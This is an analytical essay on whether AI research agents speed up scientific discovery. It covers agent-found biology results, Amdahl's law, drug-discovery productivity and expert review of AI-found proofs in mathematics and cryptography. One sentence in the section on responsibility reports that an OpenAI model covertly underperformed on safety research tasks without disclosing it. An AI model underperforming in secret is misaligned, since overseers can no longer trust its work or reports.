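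The claim that one run does six months of work doesn't include that time. Seven research groups estimated that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.1 months on average. Mitchener and colleagues estimated 4.1 months, assuming that a person would spend 15 minutes on each paper and two hours on each analysis. A human expert might have reached the same finding after reading far fewer than 1,500 papers.

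### What confirmed each result

| Result | What confirmed it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| cf-PICIs use many kinds of phage tail | Experiments the team had already done | How much the supplied papers gave away |
| Drugs against HDAC and BRD4 reduce liver scarring | Tests in laboratory-grown human tissue | Whether they are safe and effective in patients with scarred livers |
| Ripasudil helps retinal cells clear debris | A short test with beads | Whether it slows the loss of sight |
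| Kosmos's individual statements | Experts' own analyses and reading | Whether the findings matter and the proposed causes are right |

The phage hypothesis has the strongest support of the four because years of experiments had tested that very idea, but it is also the hardest one for which to tell how much the AI contributed. For ripasudil, Robin's steps are well documented, but there is little evidence that the drug would help patients. None of these results includes a clinical outcome.

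Kosmos's most ambitious finding also lacks a direct test. The hypothesis is that ageing neurons in one part of the brain make less of certain proteins called flippases, and that this exposes a signal that prompts immune cells to remove the neurons. Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern, though weaker, in a second mouse dataset, and a comparable trend in people with Alzheimer's disease. All of this evidence concerns gene activity. A direct test would restore the flippases and measure whether more neurons survive.

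### The hypotheses that nobody reports

A list of successes can't show how often a system is right. If 100 laboratories each test one hypothesis from an agent that is right 5% of the time, about five will have a discovery to announce. If ten laboratories each test one hypothesis from an agent that is right half the time, about five will also have a discovery. Someone who saw only the announcements couldn't tell the two agents apart, but a laboratory would need an average of 20 experiments per discovery with the first agent and only two with the second.

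Google says it developed Co-Scientist with researchers from over 100 institutions, but most of the publicity is about a handful of cases. The other projects may be unfinished, so their limited publicity isn't evidence that they failed. Results can also be selected before any experiment. Mitchener and colleagues mention that early runs for three of Kosmos's seven showcased discoveries gave different results depending on how people had prepared the data, but they don't show those runs. Separate runs on the same data may not reach the same discoveries either.

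*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the evidence for the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal". Maria Liakata, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the first Co-Scientist study was "more of a showcase paper" and that scientists would need to work with Google to repeat it. Independent replication may become easier, since Google announced in May 2026 that it would open the system to individual researchers.

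Studies that report their failures suggest that agents are less reliable than other studies imply. The Chalmers team published all nine yeast hypotheses it tested, and only three predictions were right. Experts found that most of Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems were wrong. Guan and colleagues also reported the target that failed, so readers can calculate how weak the evidence from their comparison is.

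None of these studies measures how well Co-Scientist's rankings predict experimental results. To do that, a laboratory could publish the full ranked list before starting, mix in an expert's suggestions, and test a random selection from the top and bottom without telling the experimenters where each idea came from. It would then have to report every result. Success rates of 40% and 20% would be fairly convincing with 50 hypotheses from each source, but almost no result would be convincing with only three from one source and two from the other.

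## Do more experiments mean faster discovery?

More experiments speed up discovery if running them was the slow part of the work and each one gives useful information about the question. Agents and robots have made many experiments faster and cheaper, but most projects have other steps that take as long as before. Drug companies ran into this problem decades ago. By 2010 they could make and test compounds far more cheaply than in 1950, but they got far fewer new drugs per dollar spent.

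### When only part of a project gets faster

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks. Reading, coding and analysis take 60 of them, and laboratory work takes the other 40. An agent then does the first part 20 times faster, in 3 weeks. The project now takes 43 weeks, so it is only about 2.3 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in an argument about parallel computers. If a share $p$ of the original time becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the overall speedup is

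$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Even if the agent took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. Halving the laboratory work as well would bring it down to 23 weeks, 4.3 times as fast as at the start.

The law assumes that the project keeps the same steps in the same order, but a team can often change the steps or their order. If the 40 weeks consist of four ten-week experiments in a row, running two of them at the same time shortens the project to 33 weeks. If a quick analysis instead shows that two of the experiments aren't worth running, the project takes 23 weeks.

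The team could also run several projects at once. Each would still take 43 weeks but need only 3 weeks of a researcher's time instead of 60, so the researcher could finish up to 20 times as many projects a year if the laboratory had room for them. If the laboratory could handle only one project at a time, it would finish one every 40 weeks. A researcher who overlapped projects before finished one every 60 weeks, so output would rise by half.

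The team could finish more projects and still make fewer discoveries. If it fills the extra places with weaker ideas, and the share of projects that lead to a discovery drops from one in five to one in ten, it will make a quarter fewer discoveries than before.

### One round of 1,000 or ten rounds of 100

Running a thousand experiments at once can reveal less than running the same number in stages, because staged experiments can be designed using earlier results. Suppose a biologist wants to find the lowest dose of a drug that kills a certain type of cell, and each test gives a clear yes or no. Testing 1,000 evenly spaced doses at once narrows the answer to about a thousandth of the range. Testing 100 doses narrows it to about a hundredth, and testing another 100 within that gap narrows it to about a ten-thousandth. The two rounds give an answer about ten times as precise with a fifth of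 the experiments. Ten rounds would in theory be far more precise still, but measurement noise would end the improvement long before that.

Running experiments in rounds also allows a change of direction. If the first 100 of 1,000 experiments show that the hypothesis was wrong or a reagent was contaminated, the other 900 can still be useful.

A single batch is better when the experiments don't build on one another, as when someone screens 1,000 approved drugs for one effect. If each experiment takes four days, running them all at once takes four days, while splitting them into ten rounds takes 40. Conditions can also change between rounds, as at Ginkgo, where the plasmid and the lysate changed halfway through the search.

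Each round of experiments often has a minimum duration. Google DeepMind points out that even an automated laboratory has to wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish. At Ginkgo, six rounds of 20-hour reactions would have taken five days even if GPT-5 and the robots had needed no time.

Clinical trials have much longer delays. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives several months for Phase 1, up to two years for Phase 2 and one to four years for Phase 3. To find out whether a treatment keeps more patients alive after five years, researchers have to follow them for five years. They can use an earlier sign instead, such as a shrinking tumour, but it may predict survival poorly.

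Some delays in drug development have little to do with biology. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) attributes slower development in 2025 to longer trials, partly because of slow recruitment, and to longer gaps between trials. Agents might well help with both.

### How many experiments does a guided search save?

Self-driving laboratories usually work in rounds, as Eve did, with software using the results so far to choose the next experiments. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected measurements of how much this helps. Their acceleration factor is

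$$AF = \frac{n_{\text{ref}}}{n_{\text{guided}}},$$

where $n_{\text{guided}}$ is the number of experiments that the guided search needs to reach a chosen result, and $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number that a reference method needs. Across 33 comparisons, the median was 6 and the range was 1.3 to 100. The factor counts experiments, not hours, so it leaves out any time that the robots save. Most of the comparisons used stored data or simulations rather than new experiments.

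More than half of the comparisons were with random search, which few chemists would use. Comparisons with people are rarer and show smaller advantages for the software. In a simulated search for the best temperature for a synthesis, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10. A harder test compared software with 50 expert chemists in finding the conditions that gave the highest yield from a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, presumably because of their knowledge of chemistry. By the 15th experiment the software was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the dataset, which none of the chemists did.

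The factor also depends heavily on how the target is defined. One laboratory searched for tough mechanical structures among 600 designs. It needed 18 times fewer experiments than a grid search by one definition and 56 times fewer by another. Yet after the same number of experiments, its best structure was only about 1.2 times as good as the reference method's.

Another reported speedup, 37.5-fold for light-emitting quantum dots, looks too high. The researchers first tested 150 recipes spread evenly over the possibilities, and the best scored 151% on a measure of light output. Software trained on those results then reached 158% in four more steps. The speedup was apparently calculated as 150 divided by 4, but the last four steps depended on the first 150, so the whole search was no shorter than the even sampling it was compared with.

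Adesiji and colleagues found that guided selection of experiments has its largest advantage over random search after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable. The advantage then shrinks as random search gradually catches up. A laboratory that can test nearly every recipe gains little from choosing the order carefully.

Robots add a separate gain in speed. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab now completes its cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, although a graduate student may still get an alert at night when a rack jams. The lab's 2023 paper, which claimed dozens of new materials, later needed a correction. If finding a recipe takes a fifth of the time needed to develop a material, finding it instantly makes the whole project only 1.25 times as fast.

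### Cheaper screening, fewer drugs per dollar

Drug discovery is the best historical test of whether running more experiments is enough to speed up discovery, because companies greatly increased their throughput and regulators counted the results. In the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry, which makes many related molecules in parallel, increased the number of compounds a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. High-throughput screening, in which robots test large collections of compounds in tiny wells, has cut the cost of testing a collection about tenfold since the mid-1990s.

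Scannell reports in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that FDA drug approvals per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the long run of exponential improvement in computer chips.

New drug approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010 and have roughly doubled since. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, half of them for rare diseases. Spending grew much faster than approvals, and most of it goes on drugs that fail. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the cost of bringing a drug to market at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010, and *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts it at over $3.5 billion.

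A huge increase in screening throughput was not enough to make drug discovery more productive. This doesn't prove that mass screening did harm, since the decline might have been steeper without it.

### Why a better assay can beat a bigger screen

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, offer a mathematical explanation. Each candidate drug has a score $Y$ in a laboratory assay and a true value $R$ in patients. Both follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between them, $\rho$, is the assay's predictive validity. A company develops the candidates that score at least $y$, and a drug succeeds if its true value is at least $r$. The share of developed drugs that succeed is then

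$$P(R \geq r \mid Y \geq y).$$

A larger screen lets the company set $y$ higher and still find a few candidates that pass. This helps only to the extent that a high score predicts success in patients.

A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Suppose 1% of all candidates would work in patients, and the company develops only the one with the highest score. The table gives the chance that this candidate works:

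| Correlation between assay and outcome | Best of 1,000 candidates | Best of 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 99% |

With a correlation of 0.5 between assay scores and results in patients, screening ten times as many candidates raises the chance of success from 21% to 32%. Improving the correlation to 0.6 does the same with no extra screening. With a very poor assay, the larger screen hardly helps, because the top scorers stand out mainly for qualities that don't matter in patients. Scannell and Bosley find that, over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 helps more than screening ten times as many candidates. They suspect that many people in drug discovery would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice.

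Several mediocre assays in a row work less well than one good one. In one example, a single assay with a correlation of 0.9 finds one success for every 14 candidates screened. Two assays at 0.7 find one for every 33, and three at 0.6 find one for every 70. A second assay can even lower the success rate if it mostly repeats the first and predicts the outcome badly.

The model also suggests that productivity fell because the best assays led to effective drugs and were then needed less. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human responses well, so companies found drugs that worked and had less reason to keep looking. Researchers moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which they keep using poor models because they have nothing better. Before 1970, researchers often tried drugs on patients very early. This was slow and would horrify people today, but one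 patient's response is an excellent predictor of how other patients will respond.

The mathematics is sound, but the historical claim is still a hypothesis because nobody has measured whether the average assay became less predictive between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley admit that estimates of predictive validity are educated guesses at best, since no one can give thousands of untested compounds to people to check the assays' predictions.

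### Other reasons for the decline

Scannell also gives an economic explanation that would hold even if assays had not become worse. When a patent expires, the drug becomes much cheaper but works just as well. Generic drugs now make up over 90% of US prescriptions, up from about a third in 1994, so a new drug for a common condition has to compete with a good, cheap one. This pushes companies towards diseases where research has mostly failed.

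Others blame regulators for becoming more cautious or companies for spending too freely while profits were growing. Many also say the easy discoveries are gone. Scannell and Bosley object that this argument is often circular, because the main evidence for it is that companies make fewer discoveries per dollar.

The improvement since about 2010 fits the predictive-validity account fairly well. Genetics has enabled better models of some cancers and rare diseases, and approvals for those diseases have risen. But the FDA's rising count also includes more drugs for small groups of patients, so more approvals don't necessarily mean more benefit. The explanations overlap too much to tell apart using approval figures.

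If predictive validity is the main constraint, companies are investing in the wrong thing. A company can patent a molecule, but once a new disease model has led to a successful trial, competitors can use the same biological mechanism without having paid for the model. Scannell thinks this gives companies too much reason to make new molecules and too little to find out which ones would help patients. In this essay, written before today's agents existed, he expected AI to have a modest near-term effect because it was making most progress on the chemistry.

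### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

The first clinical results fit that expectation. IQVIA, a health-data company, compared drug programmes at small companies that had used AI with similar programmes that had not. Roland reports that 75% of the AI programmes passed Phase I over the latest three years, a substantially higher share than the other programmes. In Phase II, the two groups had about the same success rate. Success rates for the whole industry did not change.

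Phase I mainly tests safety and dose, and Phase II is the first serious test of whether a drug works. Most of the AI programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known biological target. A better molecule might be safer and easier for the body to absorb, but it can't help much if the target is wrong. This is only a plausible explanation, because IQVIA's group is small and companies that use AI may differ in other ways.

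Raising the success rate would also help more in some phases of drug trials than in others. By the FDA's general figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% pass Phase 2 and 25% to 30% pass Phase 3, so around 6% pass all three. If every drug passed Phase 1, about 9% would pass all three. If the Phase 2 success rate doubled instead, nearly 13% would.

No drug discovered or designed with AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026, although a decision on one, zasocitinib, is due in early 2027. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, expects AI to create a backlog, with many more candidates waiting for the same Phase 2 trials. These trials can't yet show much about today's agents, because most of the drugs in them predate those agents. If agents have become much better at choosing targets, the Phase 2 figures may not show it for years.

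### Will science as a whole speed up?

The best-known argument for a large acceleration is Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI could let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He accepts that experiments and trials take time. But he argues that much of biology's progress comes from a very small number of discoveries, often new tools such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that many more brilliant researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. He also expects AI to find ways around the slow steps over time.

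This is a better argument than one based only on the number of experiments. New tools could raise predictive validity, which Scannell and Bosley think drug discovery lacks. Better drugs would also be quicker to test, because a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. A few discoveries can matter a great deal. In 2025, Deloitte's forecast return on the largest companies' drug research was 7.0%, but only 2.9% without GLP-1 drugs, the class used for obesity and diabetes.

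MacAskill and Moorhouse go further in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), arguing that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade because AI research effort is growing so much faster than human effort. But research effort is an input, and the history of drug discovery suggests that output may not keep pace. Deloitte notes that its reports since 2010 have named genomics, digital biomarkers and other technologies as likely solutions, and that each took longer to improve productivity than optimists had hoped.

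Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that output can grow without progress. The number of scientific papers published each year has grown several hundredfold since 1900, and hardly anyone thinks progress has grown to match. More papers could slow a field down if they make the important ones harder to find. Better predictions can also lead scientists to keep a bad theory. Astronomers kept the Earth at the centre of the universe for centuries by adding circles to their models to improve their predictions, and AI might have helped them do this even more successfully.

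The evidence from 2026 supports each side in different fields. Mathematics looks like Amodei's prediction, with several famous problems solved within months. Zitnik attributes earlier progress of this kind to the negligible cost of checking candidate solutions, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In the terms of Amdahl's law, almost all of the work on a mathematical proof can get faster. Google DeepMind, which has every reason to be optimistic, thinks the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is widening in most other fields. (OpenAI's rapid progress in pretraining is an interesting case between the two, but its cause is unclear.)

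The most direct evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's worry comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026), a study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics that was about 4.6% narrower, and scientists engaged with each other's follow-up work 22% less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data.

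AI probably accounts for only part of the threefold difference in output, because productive scientists with large teams may be more likely to adopt it. The narrowing is also small, and some of it could be sensible if the favoured topics are the ones where progress is possible. Most of the papers date from before research agents, when scientists used AI mainly to analyse existing data. An agent that can collect new data cheaply might make neglected topics easier to study. But thousands of laboratories using copies of the same few models could test the same ideas, as groups of identical agents already tend to do.

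## Which checks still need people, and could they be automated?

A proof checker can confirm within minutes that a theorem follows from its axioms, but someone still has to decide what the theorem means and whether anyone should act on it. In autumn 2026, panels of experts made these judgements about two machine-checked results, one from OpenAI on the strong nuclear force and one from Anthropic on encryption. Agents produce more claims than experts can judge. Software can help with most of these judgements, but some depend on what people want or are willing to take responsibility for.

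After an automatic verifier accepts a result, six judgements remain:

| Judgement | How software can help | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what people meant? | Compare it with a trusted version, or test whether it has the expected consequences | What they meant |
| Is the measure the right one? | Check how well it predicted the desired outcome in past cases | Which outcome they want |
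| Is the result new and properly credited? | Search the literature for earlier versions | How much the result owes to earlier work |
| Does it matter? | Work out its consequences and their cost | Which consequences are worth acting on |
| Does anyone understand it? | Simplify it and write explanations | Nothing, but they have to do the understanding |
| Who answers for it? | Keep a record of who did what | Who will accept the blame if it is wrong |

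### Is it the right theorem?

Lean can check a proof only against a formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \geq 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

The statement looks right but is false, because the natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this quickly.

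Other statements are much harder to read. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom Math's agents proved it. This is reasonable, because if the definitions left out a group, the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if the theorem says only that every finite simple group is on the list, it could still be proved with an extra entry that doesn't belong there.

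Sometimes the Lean code doesn't contain the main theorem at all. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, roughly one in eight, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, though a reader could easily assume that a paper with Lean code is a paper that Lean has checked. (The code is still worth having. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three papers that came without any.)

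### What five experts added to the Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that its quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a proof, which settles half of a Millennium Prize problem.

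OpenAI asked groups of outside experts to "shepherd" this and other results. According to 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), they were to understand and verify the proofs, write explanations that people could follow, check the references to earlier work, and decide how to release the material. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong force, chaired the five-member Yang–Mills committee, which also included Arthur Jaffe, a co-author of the official description of the prize problem.

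In a series of statements titled *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported in early November that it was comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November it had found two problems. The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as a test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stricter tests, and the construction passed them. A computer could run either set of tests, but it took people who knew the theory to notice that the original set was too weak.

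The other problem was that OpenAI's material did not properly credit earlier work that the construction relies on. A proof checker can't detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea.

This checking delayed publication because the committee kept the proof private while it worked. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) describes the pressure from mathematicians who wanted to see it. The Lean version was due out first, followed by 1,147 pages of ordinary text. Douglas and colleagues still think a short, fixed delay is useful because it lets a proof come out with an account of what it establishes. But they decided that a committee shouldn't set the policy it applies, and on 25 November they released everything else they had, marked as unassessed.

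### What the lattice results mean for encryption

The panel of cryptographers had to decide how a correct theorem affected systems already in use. A large quantum computer could break much of today's public-key encryption, so the US standards agency NIST has approved replacements, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The security of both depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November an unreleased Claude model found a new quantum algorithm for some of these problems.

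The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as Anthropic's papers. Anthropic had shared the papers with several of the panel's members two weeks earlier.

The theorem is about growth. If $n$ is the size of each component of the lattice and the number of components stays fixed, the running time is at most

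$$n^{O(\log n)},$$

which grows much more slowly than an exponential. To see why that doesn't settle whether the standards are safe, write the running time as $n^{c \log_2 n}$ for some constant $c$. Both standards use $n = 256$, so the attack would take

$$256^{8c} = 2^{64c}$$

steps. With $c = 1$ that is $2^{64}$, which would be very bad news. With $c = 16$ it is $2^{1024}$, which no computer will ever manage. Both are consistent with the same growth rate.

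The panel therefore set aside the theorem's measure and estimated how much computation the attack would need against the versions people use, which is what matters to a bank or a government. Breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, whereas the best older attacks, which are already impractical, need vastly less computation. Stronger versions of the standards add components rather than increase $n$, so their security doesn't depend on the kind of growth that the theorem describes. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the computation it needs, so part of this judgement is already automated.

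The advice required judgment as well as calculation. CIRG recommends continuing the switch to the new standards, because the old systems would take far fewer quantum resources to break. It also wants NIST to approve alternatives based on different mathematics, which means accepting less efficiency now to guard against an attack that may never come. The panel expects the algorithm to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten the new standards. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic says the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type that both standards use.

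CIRG also asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A failed search is stronger evidence if outsiders know how hard the company looked. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and the panel treats this, together with new theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that they are secure.

### Solving problems and understanding them

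On 11 September 2026, days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration that AI companies' goals are badly misaligned with those of mathematicians. Tao (2026) explains in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the signatories wrote it within a week because they considered the matter urgent. By 18 September, the declaration had over 7,000 signatures.

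In a declaration reported in 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), 25 Fields medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems, but object to companies using these problems as benchmarks. They argue that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real aim, which is conceptual understanding. The solution to a famous problem has usually brought a new method or concept, which other mathematicians then discuss and simplify, sometimes for decades, until students can learn it. The medallists fear that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas grow. They also complain that rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier work or identify what is new.

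Solved problems were a good proxy for understanding as long as people could hardly solve a problem without gaining some understanding. The Riemann proof, which arrived two months later, is the clearest case so far of a problem being solved without that gain.

Understanding has practical uses too. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn argues that people can't just ask for the answers they need, because without understanding they can't work out what to ask. Trying to solve a problem also teaches people things that an answer doesn't. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) that he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he discovered that if you take the differences between successive $n$th powers, then the differences between those, and so on,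 you eventually get $n!$ every time.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind doesn't think the declaration will age well. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding. The classification of finite simple groups was already more than any one person could fully absorb. He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. He is right about the history, but his answer depends on those mathematicians having enough time.

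The economist Tyler Cowen raises a different objection in *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (2026). He finds it disturbing that fewer people may carry a field's ideas in their heads, but expects enormous benefits that today's experts can't foresee. He also disputes the declaration's claim that the choices of the people who control AI will largely determine whether mathematics gains or suffers. He says the medallists give no argument for this claim.

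### Who answers for a result?

Software can make a result more reliable, but it has no job or reputation to lose if the result is wrong. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, addressed these questions three months before the medallists did. In 정 (2026), *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, the social scientist Han Woo Park summarises the declaration's message as a warning not to let AI's answers replace human judgement and responsibility. He would accept AI output as part of research if people verify it, interpret it and take final responsibility for it.

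That responsibility means little unless the person who signs can check the work. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it.

### The load on reviewers

Most of the evidence that peer review is under strain comes from people who run it or take part in it, rather than from counts of papers and reviewing hours. Google DeepMind reports that scientists are using AI to write more and more papers and grant applications. Good writing is no longer a rough sign of a careful applicant. The UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants, which may help but costs more and could favour established scientists.

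Mathematicians describe something similar. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that honest and competent use of AI seems to be only a small part of the whole, and that the much larger part is "a total mess". Sang-il Oum of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science told 정 that he sees more and more papers by people without mathematical training who used a language model to settle a small question and often don't understand the result. Both are well placed to notice such a trend, but neither gives figures for it.

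If an expert needed a week to check each of OpenAI's 722 papers, one person would take about 14 years. Running the checks can also require more memory than a reviewer's computer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

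### 200 claims a week

Suppose agents in some field produce 200 claims a week, of which 20% are true, and experts have time to check 20. If the experts choose at random, they confirm 4 true claims a week.

If software screens the claims first, the experts check only the ones it flags. Suppose it flags 80% of the true claims (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of the false ones (its specificity). It then flags 32 of the 40 true claims and 16 of the 160 false ones, 48 in all. Two-thirds of those are true, so the same 20 weekly checks now confirm about 13. But 28 flagged claims go unchecked each week. After a year the backlog is 1,456 claims, and if the experts take them in order, a new claim waits about 73 weeks.

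| Situation | Claims flagged per week | True claims confirmed | Growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen described above | 48 | 13 | 28 |
| The same screen, with 200 extra false claims | 68 | 9 | 48 |
| A screen that wrongly passes 30% of false claims | 80 | 8 | 60 |
| A perfect screen | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| The original screen, with 40 expert checks | 48 | 27 | 8 |

Extra weak claims lengthen the queue and take up checks that would have confirmed other claims, so an agent that doubles its output can reduce the number of discoveries. Even a perfect screen can't raise that number above 20, because the experts can check only 20 claims.

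### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer would be the screen in this example. Google DeepMind suggests trying agents first on fairly objective tasks, such as finding errors. Many journals and funders ban AI in peer review, but reviewers often use it secretly, so nobody learns how well it works.

The 90% specificity is probably too high for interpretations of data. Kosmos did worst on these in its audit, and a reviewer built on a similar model might accept wrong ones just as easily. If the screen passes 30% of false claims instead of 10%, the experts confirm 8 true claims instead of 13 (third row of the table).

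Some developers are trying to automate the check that a formal statement matches its paper. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that a tool called HumanLean flags such mismatches and that a test on nine papers found no errors. Nine papers are too few to show much, since a true error rate of 28% would still produce nine clean papers about one time in 20. Planting mismatches in correct papers and counting how many the tool finds would be more informative.

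### Random audits

If experts check only the claims that the screen passes, they will learn how often those are false, but not which true claims it rejects. In the example, it rejects 152 claims a week, eight of them true. Those eight may include some of the most original ideas because, according to Google DeepMind, agents tuned for caution can drift towards what is safe and already known.

Suppose the experts spend two of their 20 weekly checks on random claims from the rejected pile. They would confirm about one fewer result a week. After a year they would have audited 104 rejected claims and found five or six true ones. If the screen were really catching only half of the true claims, they would find about 13. So audits would probably expose a bad screen, but it could take most of a year.

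### Machine-readable provenance

Google DeepMind also proposes "Human-AI Interaction Cards", short records of the prompts and outputs behind a result's main ideas. An agent's harness could add a list of every document the agent opened, in a format that other programs can search. The list would take little effort to produce, and it would have given the Yang–Mills committee a good place to start when it checked the credits.

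A complete list of the documents an agent consulted wouldn't settle the hardest disputes. It would omit ideas the model absorbed in training, and people are still arguing about training data in the Navier–Stokes case. It also wouldn't show which of 500 papers supplied the important step.

### More laboratories

For claims about nature, the obvious remedy is to run more tests. Google DeepMind wants governments to open existing facilities to researchers with AI-generated hypotheses and to build shared automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of such laboratories, and DeepMind has its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London.

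In the queue example, doubling the number of checks raises the weekly total from 13 to 27, more than a perfect screen could achieve. It is also the most expensive of these remedies and would take the longest to arrive. Automated laboratories suit only some fields, and they can't help with a result like the Yang–Mills proof, where the committee asked what a theorem meant and whose work it used.
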